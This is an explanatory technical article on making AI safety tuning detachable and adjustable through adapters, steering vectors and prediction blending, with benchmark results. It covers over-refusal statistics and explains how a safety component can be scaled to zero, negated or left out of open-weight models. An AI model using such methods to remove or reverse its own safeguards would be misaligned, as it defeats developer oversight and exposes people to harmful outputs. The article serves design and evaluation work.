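# Adjustable and detachable safety tuning in AI models

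## What it means to make safety tuning detachable and adjustable

Safety tuning is training that makes an AI language model decline or redirect harmful requests. Developers usually apply it to the whole model, changing the same billions of numbers that store its grammar, chemistry and arithmetic. They can also store it as a separate add-on with a strength setting. Whoever controls that setting may be able to strengthen the safety tuning, weaken it, switch it off or reverse it.

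### From starting model to assistant

A language model is a network of numerical weights. In the first phase of training, called pre-training, developers adjust those weights on an enormous body of text until the network predicts the next word well. The resulting model continues documents but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has only been pre-trained, continues with George W. Bush's name, then with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, outputs only Bush's name and dates of office.

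Those later stages are called post-training, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attribute a growing share of the gains in AI capability to them. In Lambert's outline, the developer first trains the model on good examples of questions with answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a separate "reward model" to predict which one they would choose. Finally, the developer has the assistant write many answers, scores them with the reward model and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is preference tuning, which trains a model to give answers people prefer, including in tone. Safety tuning often uses the same methods on different examples, where the preferred answer to a harmful request is a refusal or a redirection.

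"Starting model" means the model before the tuning under discussion, which may already have had other tuning. In *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025) started from Zephyr-7B, a chat model that already followed instructions but had no explicit safety training.

### Where the tuning lands

It would be convenient if safety tuning settled in one corner of the network. Mostly it doesn't. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after each stage of post-training. Training on example answers left only 6 to 15% of the weights unchanged. Preference tuning and other reinforcement learning left far more alone, between 68.5 and 96%, but the weights that did move lay scattered through nearly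 every matrix in nearly every layer. (These figures cover post-training in general; nobody in that study isolated the safety part.)

Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found that a preference for harmless over harmful tasks is small or near zero in models that have only been pre-trained and emerges during post-training. The preference then extends beyond the assistant's own replies and affects the model's predictions of what the user will write next.

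Researchers disagree somewhat about how far the safety part of a model can be isolated after tuning. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) reports a search for directions, in the weights and in the network's internal activity, that belong to safety alone. The directions that strongly affected behaviour amplified useful and harmful answers alike. Other groups have located components tied to refusal in particular model families. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review, argues that this supports the idea that some refusal behaviour is modular, but is not evidence that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. That seems right, because a component that matters for refusal may not contain all of the safety tuning, and may contain other things as well.

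Anyone with copies of a model from before and after post-training can subtract one from the other, but the difference contains everything the model learned from that training, including tone, formatting and refusals. Scaling the difference therefore scales all of them. To scale safety alone, a developer has to train it separately and store the result as a detachable component, meaning tuning kept apart from the starting model so that someone can scale it or leave it out.

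### Two formulas

One common form of detachable component is the adapter, a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour. The usual kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. The developer freezes the starting weights and trains two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as the large matrix it modifies. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, two thin matrices of rank 16 need only 131,072. Adding the product to the starting weights gives the tuned model, and multiplying it by a number first gives a model tuned more or less strongly:

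θ(α) = θ₀ + αΔ

Here θ₀ is the starting weights, Δ is the change that tuning makes to each weight, and α is the strength. A strength of 1 gives exactly the tuned model. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) showed that the same formula works for a full set of tuned weights.

If a weight is 0.50 in the starting model and safety tuning adds 0.12 to it, the weight is 0.62 at strength α = 1, 0.56 at α = 0.5, and 0.50 again at α = 0. At α = −1 it is 0.38, a value it has in neither the starting model nor the tuned one. Applying a component with a negative strength is called negation.

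A steering vector leaves the weights alone. It is a direction that software adds to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes while it reads and writes:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at some layer and v is the steering vector. To build v, a developer runs contrasting prompts through the model and records how the activations differ. Willison, in *Representation Engineering*, gives the example of "Act extremely happy" and "Act extremely sad". *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) describes using hundreds of varied pairs, which reduces noise in the vector.

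*Why Steering Works* (2026) treats weight tuning, LoRA and steering as versions of one kind of update. It reports that stronger updates of all three kinds produce more of the intended trait, but also more incoherence and more ignored instructions. *DAgent* (2025) notes that a developer can either merge a trained LoRA into the weights or keep it as a plug-in. Merging fixes the LoRA at the strength the developer chose, because there is no longer a separate part to scale.

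Notation varies enough to cause mistakes. The strength discussed here, α, multiplies the finished adapter. LoRA also has a constant written α, which *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes as a fixed scaling number, but that constant is part of how the adapter is built. Krishna and colleagues use a number λ on a reversed scale, where 1 means no safety component and 0 means all of it.

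### Why −1 need not undo +1

Changing α from 1 to −1 exactly reverses the change to the weights, but it may not reverse the change in behaviour, because a network is not linear. Suppose the toy weight feeds a unit that multiplies an input of 1 by the weight, subtracts 0.50 and passes on the result only if it is positive. In the starting model the unit passes on 0. At α = 1 it passes on 0.12. At α = −1 the result is −0.12, so the unit passes on 0, just as it did in the starting model. A large model chains together a vast number of steps like this one.

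If a network were linear around its starting weights, its output would follow

f(θ₀ + αΔ) ≈ f(θ₀) + α(Δ · ∇f)

where ∇f is the rate at which the output changes with each weight. Doubling α would double the effect and reversing it would reverse the effect. Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested this on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They tuned the models on eight image tasks and then applied the same weight changes to a straight-line approximation of each network. With all eight changes added together, one model averaged 71.4% accuracy and its straight-line version 57.1%, so the tuning had relied on the curved part. They also found that the changes interfered with one another more once strengths passed 1. These are image models, and the numbers won't carry over to a chat assistant, but the warning about large strengths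 probably does.

Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large, a small early language model, on toxic comments, which raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Negating the same change lowered the share from 4.8% to 0.8%. The researchers chose the strength of the negation by testing on held-out data, so it need not be exactly −1. The rise was 52 points and the fall was 4, though the ratios are closer, at twelvefold and sixfold. A rate that starts near zero has little room to fall. By the same reasoning, negating a safety component should do little further damage to a model that already answers most harmful requests, but could do much more to one that refuses many of them.

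The effect of a steering vector can also be hard to predict from its strength. Lambert reports a nearly linear relation between strength and measured personality for nine of ten vectors. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested 50 behaviours at strengths from 1 to 20 and found that the trait usually rose, peaked and then declined, while coherence fell. These results could both be true if the experiments covered different parts of the same curve, but this is hard to confirm because strengths are not comparable across vectors. The same strength, α, can also produce different behaviour in different conversations because, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out, the formula does not account for how much of the trait is already present.

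### Three settings that can look alike on screen

A slider marked "Caution" in an app may simply rewrite the prompt, the text that goes to the model along with the user's message. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) describes a careful version of this approach, in which an organisation writes out its safety rules and a specially trained model follows them. When GPT-4o mini received rules and five worked examples without the special training, its score for helpful answers that followed the rules fell from 0.281 to 0.222.

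A safety slider may adjust a filter, a separate classifier that blocks inputs or outputs without changing the model. Lowering the slider lets more through. Alternatively, the slider may set α, a factor that scales the safety tuning itself. Some systems combine methods. The one in *Safety Context Injection* (2026) blocks clearly dangerous requests and passes the rest to the model with safety text attached.

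| What the slider changes | At its lowest position | Below zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text in the prompt | The model keeps its trained refusals, though the text may bend them | No meaning |
| The filter's threshold | The filter blocks nothing; the model keeps its trained refusals | No meaning |
| The strength of the tuning | The starting model, without the safety component | Moves past the starting model, away from the tuned one |

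A single refusal looks much the same in all three cases, so a tester has to know the mechanism before deciding which settings to try.

### Why anyone wants a dial

The oldest complaint is needless refusal. Lambert recalls that chat models in 2023 would refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, and adds that such cases have since become less prominent. Needless refusals persist in specialist work. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave each model twelve benign biology prompts, five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 55 of the 60 trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 25, while DeepSeek R1 refused in none of its 180 trials, which also included riskier prompts. A setting for the strength of safety tuning would help only where the tuning, rather than a filter, causes the refusals.

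Norms also differ by country and by use. Zhang and colleagues mention alcohol, which is legal for adults in most Western countries and prohibited in many others, and game studios that need violent dialogue. These differences are a good argument for making safety adjustable, but a weaker one for adjusting it with a single number, because no value of α can capture their sample rules for a game studio, which allow blood and dead bodies but exclude severed limbs.

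The alignment tax is the loss of general ability that comes with safety or preference tuning. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) defines it for reasoning as the drop in performance relative to the model before safety training. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports drops of 15.16 and 14.64 points in two reasoning models trained to refuse directly. The tax can grow as tuning strength increases. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B scored 82.22 on school mathematics at strength 0 and 65.50 at strength 2. Llama 3.1 8B lost only about two points over the same range, and both models became more truthful.

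Krishna and colleagues measured what a detachable component could save. Their safety measure was effectively the unsafe-response rate, the share of test prompts to which a model gives an answer judged harmful.

| Zephyr-7B | Unsafe-response rate | General knowledge score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No safety tuning | 85% | 51.2 |
| Ordinary safety tuning | 34% | 46.0 |
| Detachable component, active only on inputs classified as unsafe | 26% | 48.7 |

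However, the tax is not inevitable. *EvalSafetyGap* treats it as dependent on training and testing conditions, and the training method in *SAVeR$^2$* aims to avoid it. If such methods work well, this reason for making safety tuning adjustable becomes weaker.

The last reason to make safety tuning detachable is speed. When someone finds a new way around a model's refusals, a developer whose safety tuning is mixed into the weights has to retrain and redeploy the whole model, which Krishna and colleagues call highly impractical. A separate component is quicker to replace, and *SafeGene* (2026) proposes one that developers could reuse across related models. Its strength could stay fixed at 1, since quick replacement doesn't require adjustability. Needless refusals and the alignment tax are reasons to use settings between 0 and 1, but none of these reasons supports a setting below 0.

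### The range, and who holds the weights

The safety of such a control depends partly on the range it allows. A slider from 0 to 1 keeps the toy weight between 0.50 and 0.62, and the worst model it can produce at either end is one the developer has presumably already tested. A slider that reaches −1 also allows weights down to 0.38, where the model may be untested. Limits are easy to write into software. For example, *PERSONA* (2026), a system for steering personality, clips its strengths to between −2 and +2. A provider can also set a minimum level of protection that the user's setting cannot lower.

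The other fact is who holds the weights. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers, and people use it through an app or programming interface. The provider's software applies α, so the provider can enforce its limits. Zhang and colleagues rely on this control. In their approach, the provider reviews each set of safety rules, accepts rules only from authorised people and never exposes the controllable model directly to end users. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and change them. If the safety component comes as a separate file, the user can leave it out, and they can edit the code to change the slider's range. How much that matters depends on the marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. People who download an ordinary open-weight model can already retrain it.

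## Building tuning whose strength can be changed

A developer who builds an adjustable component has to choose what the strength multiplies. Scaling a change to the weights takes little compute, but behaviour may not change in proportion. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called DeRa that instead blends the predictions of the starting model and the tuned model, leaving both sets of weights unchanged. Each DeRa setting approximates the model that the developer would have got from stronger or weaker tuning.

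### Blending two models' predictions

In preference tuning, a reward r(y) measures how much people would like answer y. If the developer maximised the reward alone, the model would learn to exploit faults in the measure, which researchers call reward hacking. The usual objective therefore has two terms:

maximise E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y) is the probability that the tuned model gives answer y, and π_ref(y) is the probability that the starting model gives it. The first term is the average reward, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers the tuned model gives. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities move apart. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

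Putting the definition of KL into the objective turns it into a single average:

−β · E[ log( π(y) / (π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)) ) ]

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the divergence between π and a distribution proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). A divergence is never negative, so the best possible model is the one that makes it zero:

π_aligned(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", with the probabilities scaled so that they add up to 1.

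Now suppose the developer would like to know what a penalty of β/λ would have produced. With λ = 2 the penalty is half as large and the tuning correspondingly stronger. The best model would be proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(λr(y)/β). Nobody has to train it, because the previous line already gives exp(r(y)/β) as the ratio of the tuned model to the starting model, up to a constant. Substituting that ratio gives

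π_λ(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1−λ) · π_aligned(y)^λ

The reward no longer appears in the formula, so computing the blend requires only the two models. The first factor comes from the starting model and the second from the tuned model. At λ = 0 the blend is the starting model, and at λ = 1 it is the tuned model. When λ is above 1, the first exponent is negative, so the formula divides by the starting model's probabilities and exaggerates whatever the tuning changed.

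Suppose a model will open a reply with either a curt word or a friendly one. Their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 before tuning, and 0.2 and 0.8 after. At λ = 0.5, both words get √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4, which scales to 0.5 each. At λ = 2, the curt word gets 0.2²/0.8 = 0.05 and the friendly word gets 0.8²/0.2 = 3.2, which scale to about 0.015 and 0.985.

| λ | Curt | Friendly | Odds of friendly to curt |
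| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 to 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.985 | 64 to 1 |

Each further step of 1 multiplies the odds by 16, so at λ = 10 they are about 275 billion to one. That helps to explain why very high settings go wrong: every small preference that the tuning introduced, accidental ones included, becomes a near certainty. Where the tuning changed nothing, the blend changes nothing either. If both models had put the words at 0.8 and 0.2, every λ would give 0.8 and 0.2. (The formula also accepts a λ below zero, which makes the reply curter than the starting model's.)

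The derivation concerns whole answers, but there are too many possible answers to add up their probabilities. DeRa therefore applies the formula to one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Both models compute a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The software multiplies the tuned model's logits by λ and the starting model's by 1 − λ, adds the results, converts the sums into probabilities and picks a token. This is an approximation because the blend ignores what is likely to follow each token.

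Liu and colleagues checked the approximation by retraining models with different penalties. They tuned a small model to summarise Reddit posts and compared blended and retrained versions at values of λ from 0.5 to 10. Google's PaLM 2 judged the summaries of 1,000 posts. The two versions generally performed alike, even at λ above 1, and some settings above 1 beat the original tuning. A simpler test rewarded only summary length, with a target of 40 to 50 tokens. Blending and retraining gave similar lengths, but the summaries got worse as the length reward rose.

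Their safety evidence is thinner, consisting of one prompt that asked Zephyr-7B how to make a fake credit card. At λ = 0 the model complied, and at λ = 1 it warned against the idea. At λ = 1/6 it expressed disapproval but still gave a general overview, which shows that an intermediate setting can produce the tone of a refusal without actually refusing. At λ = 10, the words in the output ran together. In another task, rewriting arguments about student debt, the text was faithful at λ = 2 but consisted of copied sentences and stray characters at λ = 5. The highest usable setting seems to depend on the models and the task, so a builder can't simply reuse a value from another system.

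DeRa runs two full models, which doubles the time and memory needed to generate text. Liu and colleagues mention averaging the two models' weights as a substitute that needs less computation, but it performed worse. They also suggest using DeRa to find a good strength and then retraining at that strength.

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* replaces the retraining with distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce the blended predictions. The experiment started from a small DeepSeek reasoning model and a tuned version of it that reasons more briefly, which had taken 3,800 GPU-hours to train. After 200 training steps on blended predictions at λ = 2, the new model used 42% fewer tokens than the starting model, compared with 34% fewer for the tuned version, and both solved 37.5% of the problems in a 2024 mathematics competition. At λ = 10 the saving reached 51%, but accuracy fell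 back to roughly the starting model's 30%. Distillation produces one ordinary model with the strength fixed, so it suits a developer who wants to choose a strength but not to offer a choice. (DeRaDiff is a version of DeRa for models that generate images.)

### Sharing the starting model's computation

In DeRa the second model repeats a great deal of work that the first has already done. Krishna and colleagues, at Apple, avoid most of the repetition. Their Disentangled Safety Adapter takes the starting model's internal activations as its input and computes logits of its own. It writes nothing back, so the starting model's own computation stays the same whether or not the adapter is running. The software then blends the two sets of logits:

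softmax[λ · z_base + (1 − λ) · z_adapter]

Softmax converts logits into probabilities. This λ runs in the opposite direction from DeRa's, with 1 meaning no safety adapter and 0 meaning the adapter alone. An engineer who carried over λ = 1 from DeRa, expecting full safety tuning, would switch the safety tuning off, and no crash would reveal the mistake. The corresponding strength is α = 1 − λ. Krishna and colleagues also keep λ between 0 and 1, so their control can neither exaggerate nor reverse the safety tuning.

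They tried several ways of building the adapter. The smallest version was a narrow copy of the network that ran alongside the original. It added less than 1% to the computation but produced poor answers. A better version of this copy predicted a correction to the starting model's logits and added about the same amount of computation. The largest version duplicated the model's last two layers and trained only the duplicates. It shared all the earlier layers with the original and added about 6% to the computation.

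The researchers scored safety with StrongREJECT, which measures how useful a model's answers to harmful requests are, and conversation with MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that another model marks out of 10. Ordinary LoRA safety tuning cut the StrongREJECT score by 93% and kept 90% of the MT-Bench score. The duplicated layers at full strength cut the StrongREJECT score by 86% and kept 92% of the MT-Bench score. The correction adapter did best at λ = 0.4, where the figures were only 45% and 91%. Turning the adapter up further quickly spoiled the writing, which is unsurprising because the researchers had trained it to adjust the starting model's predictions, and at λ = 0 none of those predictions are left to adjust.

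All of those versions apply the adapter to every prompt. Krishna and colleagues then added a small classifier that uses the same activations to label each prompt safe or unsafe. If the prompt is labeled safe, the software sets λ to 1 and the starting model answers alone. Otherwise, the software applies the safety adapter at whatever strength the developer has chosen. In tests on other models, classifiers of this kind detected unsafe prompts about as well as a separate full-sized classifier, and they added less than 1% to the computation, compared with 100% for the separate classifier.

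| Zephyr-7B | MT-Bench (higher is better) | MMLU, general knowledge (higher is better) | StrongREJECT (lower is safer) | JailbreakBench, % safe answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety tuning | 7.07 | 51.20 | 0.58 | 15 |
| Ordinary LoRA safety tuning | 6.37 | 45.99 | 0.04 | 66 |
| Duplicated layers with switch | 7.07 | 50.15 | 0.11 | 55 |
| Correction adapter with switch | 6.89 | 48.69 | 0.04 | 74 |

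Bad writing could account for some of the apparent safety in the last row, which looks like the best result. That row uses the correction adapter at λ = 0, the setting at which the writing deteriorated when there was no switch, and StrongREJECT gives low scores to unhelpful answers as well as to refusals. MT-Bench would hardly detect the problem, because its questions are harmless and the switch should keep the adapter off. The duplicated layers have weaker safety scores but are easier to trust.

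The table also compares an adapter that is fully on with one that is fully off, so it is better evidence for switching the adapter on and off than for adjusting its strength. Safety then depends on the classifier, because if it misses a harmful prompt, a model with no safety tuning answers.

### Adding a layer at the bottom

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, add the extra part at the start of the network instead. They copy the first layer, put the copy in front of the original and set its output weights to zero, so that it passes its input through unchanged when training begins. They then train only this new layer, about 2% of the parameters in Llama 3.1 8B, on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When the model runs, one stream of activations goes through the new layer and another skips it. Both continue through the rest of the network, and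 the software blends the two resulting sets of logits using a weight λ. As in DeRa, 0 turns the tuning off and 1 applies it at full strength.

Zhu and colleagues chose the bottom layer because tuning works better there. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers, Llama 3.1 8B scored 24.8% when they trained only its bottom layer and 8.2% when they trained only its top layer. But changing the first layer alters the input to every later layer, so the model has to do almost all its computation twice, whereas changing only the last two layers leaves everything below them as it was. The design uses less memory than DeRa because it loads only one set of weights. It still has to store more intermediate results for the text so far, and *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, which develops the design further, reports slower generation. Merging the two streams early would reduce the computation,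 but it often made the model output strings of exclamation marks.

Here is how the scores changed with strength:

| Strength λ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Arena-Hard (%) | 3.6 | 14.0 | 24.4 | 29.8 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard (%) | 8.3 | 30.5 | 45.1 | 50.8 | 50.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MT-Bench, second turn | 7.01 | 7.53 | 6.70 | 5.94 | 5.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics (%) | 57.0 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 57.9 | 54.7 |

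The top row shows the pattern a developer would want from a slider. Qwen's Arena-Hard score also rises and then levels off, but its replies to follow-up questions get worse beyond λ = 0.5, a problem that testing on single questions alone would have missed. Zhu and colleagues attribute it to the preference data, which contained only single questions. Lowering λ from 2 for the first reply to 0.3 for the second helped, giving a second-turn score of 7.71. A further round of ordinary conversation training beforehand also helped, after which the score fell only from 7.20 to 7.06 over the whole range.

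Nor does the alignment tax always grow steadily. Llama's mathematics score improved up to λ = 1 before it declined.

Using one set of weights also seems to cost some quality in larger models. At λ = 2, *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* reports Arena-Hard scores of 58.0% for DeRa and 50.3% for the added layer on Qwen2.5-7B, and 36.3% and 34.3% on Llama 3.1 8B. On two smaller models the added layer did better. (I would not lean on the other scores for the smaller models. DeRa's two results on another benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, are identical for both, which looks like a copying error.)

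The more serious gap for safety tuning is that Zhu and colleagues did not test harmful requests. They trained on general preferences and measured helpfulness, knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness. Their results show that one added layer can give fairly smooth control over preference tuning, but not whether refusals would change as smoothly.

### Letting the prompt set the strength

Krishna and colleagues suggest replacing their on-off switch with a smooth function of the classifier's score, so that a doubtful prompt would get a moderate amount of safety tuning. *CLEAR* (2026) describes a system that works much like this, with a LoRA as the safety component:

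h′ = (W + g · ΔW)h

W is one of the model's original weight matrices, ΔW is the change that the safety LoRA makes to it, and h is the input to that matrix. The factor g has the same role as α, but a small network called the gate, rather than the user, sets it to a value between 0 and 1 for each prompt.

The model processes the prompt with the safety LoRA off, and the gate computes g from the activations of three layers. The model then processes the prompt again with the LoRA at strength g and writes the whole reply at that strength. The main extra computation is the second pass over the prompt, which should matter little for a short question and more for a long document.

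The training set contained 261,559 prompts, about half of them harmful. It included disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that look alarming. The gate learned from yes-or-no labels, with an added penalty whenever it didn't score a harmful prompt above a harmless one by a set margin. The LoRA learned only from harmful prompts paired with safe replies.

| Llama 3 8B Instruct (%) | Successful attacks, HarmBench | Harmless prompts refused, XSTest | School mathematics | General knowledge, MMLU |
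| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 32.25 | 2.8 | 75.06 | 66.76 |
| Safety tuning of all weights | 2.00 | 10.8 | 66.34 | 63.86 |
| Safety LoRA, always on | 0.00 | 6.4 | 66.72 | 64.18 |
| Safety LoRA with gate | 0.50 | 4.8 | 73.46 | 63.62 |

The gate removes most of the drop in mathematics scores but none of the drop in general knowledge scores, where the gated model scores lowest of the four. If g were exactly 0 on ordinary exam questions, the model would give the same answers as the starting model, so the gate must be leaving the safety LoRA partly on. On a smaller model, Gemma 2 2B, the gated version refused 9.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.4% for a LoRA that was always on.

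Results on four Qwen2.5 models suggest the same thing. The average value of g was only 0.07 to 0.24 higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones, while a clean separation would give a difference close to 1. Yet the system cut the success rate of HarmBench attacks to 2% or less on all four models. Perhaps the LoRA works well at partial strength, or perhaps it is applied fairly strongly to most prompts. Either way, a builder should check the actual values of g before saying that such a system doesn't affect harmless requests.

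*CLEAR* acknowledges that an unsafe prompt with a low score can bypass the safety LoRA, and its safety tests cover only single-turn conversations. A provider could create a manual control by multiplying g by a setting it chooses, but that would be a new system that needs its own tests.

### Raising the strength during a suspicious session

Providers that host a model may want to add protection when a user seems to be attacking it, without ending the conversation. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) describes a component designed for this purpose. Its values come from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, a long document about how they should behave and why.

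The researchers had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 stories and advice conversations that illustrate the constitution. It wrote a similar number to illustrate an invented handbook on careful work, which has sections such as "Mistakes and spoiled work" and nothing about ethics. They trained one LoRA on each collection and subtracted the second from the first:

ΔW = ΔW_constitution − ΔW_handbook

Both LoRAs pick up the style of the synthetic documents, so subtracting one from the other should remove the style and keep the values. The researchers trained the LoRAs on a version of Qwen3.5-4B that had only been pre-trained, then attached the result of the subtraction to the post-trained version without further adjustment. That result has about 426,000 parameters, compared with the model's four billion. Neither collection of documents contained ordinary harmful requests or jailbreaks, which are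 prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

The subtraction seems to help. In ActorAttack, an attacking model works up to a harmful request over many turns. The constitution LoRA alone lowered the attack's success rate by 15 to 22 percentage points, and the difference between the two LoRAs lowered it by 28 to 48. The handbook LoRA alone made the model more vulnerable to most single-turn attacks. Applying it at a strength of −1 also weakened the model's defences, so subtracting it does more than reverse a harmful change.

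Lowet and Kurzeja tested α at 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25 on three training runs that differed only in their random seed. They used four single-turn attacks, two multi-turn attacks and two sets of harmless prompts that models often refuse. For comparison, they tested a steering vector for refusal at strengths of 0.15, 0.3 and 0.5. As the strength rose, the model resisted more attacks but complied with fewer harmless requests, and the trade-off was fairly smooth. Against multi-turn attacks, the adapter gave a better trade-off than the steering vector across the tested range. The researchers also made a version whose steering varies with the model's activations. It beat the steering vector on multi-turn attacks only at α = 1 and above, with more needless refusals.

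Smoothness within one training run does not make the scale reliable from one run to another. These are the results at α = 1:

| Qwen3.5-4B | Crescendo attacks that succeed (%) | ActorAttack attacks that succeed (%) | Refusal score on harmless XSTest prompts (%) | Coding tasks passed (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without the adapter | 99 | 95 | 5 | 46 |
| Training run 1 | 83 | 63 | 21 | 24 |
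| Training run 2 | 78 | 67 | 12 | 27 |
| Training run 3 | 65 | 47 | 40 | 24 |

Crescendo is another multi-turn attack. The refusal score counts a partial refusal as half. Needless refusals ranged from 12% to 40% across runs with the same recipe and setting. A provider that retrains such an adapter would have to measure the new one and relabel the scale, because users' saved settings may no longer have the same effect. The adapter is also only a partial defence, since about half or more of these attacks succeeded in every run.

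Lowet and Kurzeja describe the drop in coding performance as moderate, which seems an understatement because the pass rate nearly halved. General knowledge scores fell by about 4 points from 74, and school mathematics scores by 3 or less from 96. The strength sweep did not include coding, so nobody knows yet whether a setting of 0.5 would preserve coding performance.

The adapter does have a clear advantage over written safety instructions in long contexts. The researchers put up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book on the history of the horse between the instructions and an attack. As the gap grew, the instructions lost their effect, until the model did worse with them than without them. The adapter, which acts on every token, kept working. This is a reason for providers to choose a slider that scales an adapter over one that rewrites the prompt for long conversations.

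### Comparing the designs

| Design | Added running cost | How the strength behaves | Loss of ability | What is left after detaching it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeRa | A second full model, so double the time and memory | Close to retraining in summarisation; incoherent at high settings elsewhere | Less fluent at high settings | Whichever starting model the developer used |
| Disentangled Safety Adapter, duplicated layers | About 6%, or under 8% with the switch | Adjustable from 0 to 1; on or off in the switch tests | General knowledge 51.2 to 50.2 with the switch | Zephyr-7B with no safety tuning |
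| Added bottom layer | Almost all the computation twice, with one set of weights | Fairly smooth from 0 to 2 on single questions, but not on follow-ups | At λ = 1, mathematics 82.2 to 72.7 (Qwen) or 57.0 to 60.7 (Llama) | A model that follows instructions, without the preference tuning |
| CLEAR | One extra pass over the prompt, plus a small LoRA | Continuous but automatic | Mathematics 75.1 to 73.5, general knowledge 66.8 to 63.6 (Llama) | Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already has safety tuning |
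| Constitutional adapter | A very small LoRA | Fairly smooth from 0.5 to 1.25, but different for each training run | Coding 46 to about 25 | Qwen3.5-4B, already post-trained |

The losses of ability were measured on different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the designs. The resources needed to run each design are easier to compare. DeRa suits a developer who already has both models and wants to explore a range of strengths before training anything, but it takes a lot of computation to serve the public this way. For a control that stays in the product, the duplicated layers and the constitutional adapter have the most relevant evidence, because their developers varied the strength and measured both responses to harmful requests and some of the loss in ordinary use. That evidence comes mainly from two models, with 7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and larger models may behave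 differently.

Anyone who holds the separate parts can easily detach the tuning in any of the five designs, because each design leaves the starting model's weights unchanged. Merging a LoRA into the weights or distilling the blend into one model prevents this, but it also makes the tuning's strength impossible to adjust.

How safe a model remains after its safety component is detached varies far more than the effort of detaching it. Zephyr-7B without its adapter gave safe answers to 15% of the JailbreakBench prompts. Llama 3 8B Instruct without CLEAR's LoRA still refused 88.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, because Meta had already trained it to refuse. The tests differ, but in both cases the builder chooses how much safety tuning to put in the starting model, where detaching the component can't remove it, and how much to put in the component.

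## Testing an adapter at every strength, including below zero

Leaving some safety tuning in the starting model determines much of how the model behaves at strength 0. The developer still has to test how it behaves at other strengths, such as 0.5, 1.5 and −1. Negative strengths need testing even if the product's slider stops at 0, because anyone who has the adapter as a separate file can apply it at a negative strength.

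### Adding and subtracting weights

Scaling an adapter is one case of task arithmetic, which Ilharco and colleagues introduced in 2022. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights before and after tuning. A developer can scale a task vector, add it to another one, or subtract it from a model. The vector can come from a different model, as long as both models have the same architecture.

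Adding two vectors from different image tasks produced a single model that kept 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. The researchers also subtracted the vector for each of eight image tasks from a large CLIP model. Average accuracy on those tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test used as the control, fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%.

They also applied random vectors of the same size. These lowered ImageNet accuracy just as much but left accuracy on the eight tasks at 60.9%, so the direction of the change mattered as well as its size. A safety tester can run the same check. If a random change raises the unsafe-response rate as much as negating the adapter does, the model's safety tuning is fragile in general, and the adapter's direction is not the cause.

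### What to measure at each strength

At every strength, a tester needs to measure the model's unsafe-response rate, the share of harmless requests it refuses, its general ability and its fluency, because a broken model can score very well on any one of these.

Fluency is the easiest thing to forget to test. When Ilharco and colleagues trained GPT-2 directly away from toxic comments, the share of toxic outputs fell to 0.0%, but perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose from 16.4 to more than 10 billion. Negating the toxic task vector left a small share of toxic outputs but raised perplexity only to 16.9.

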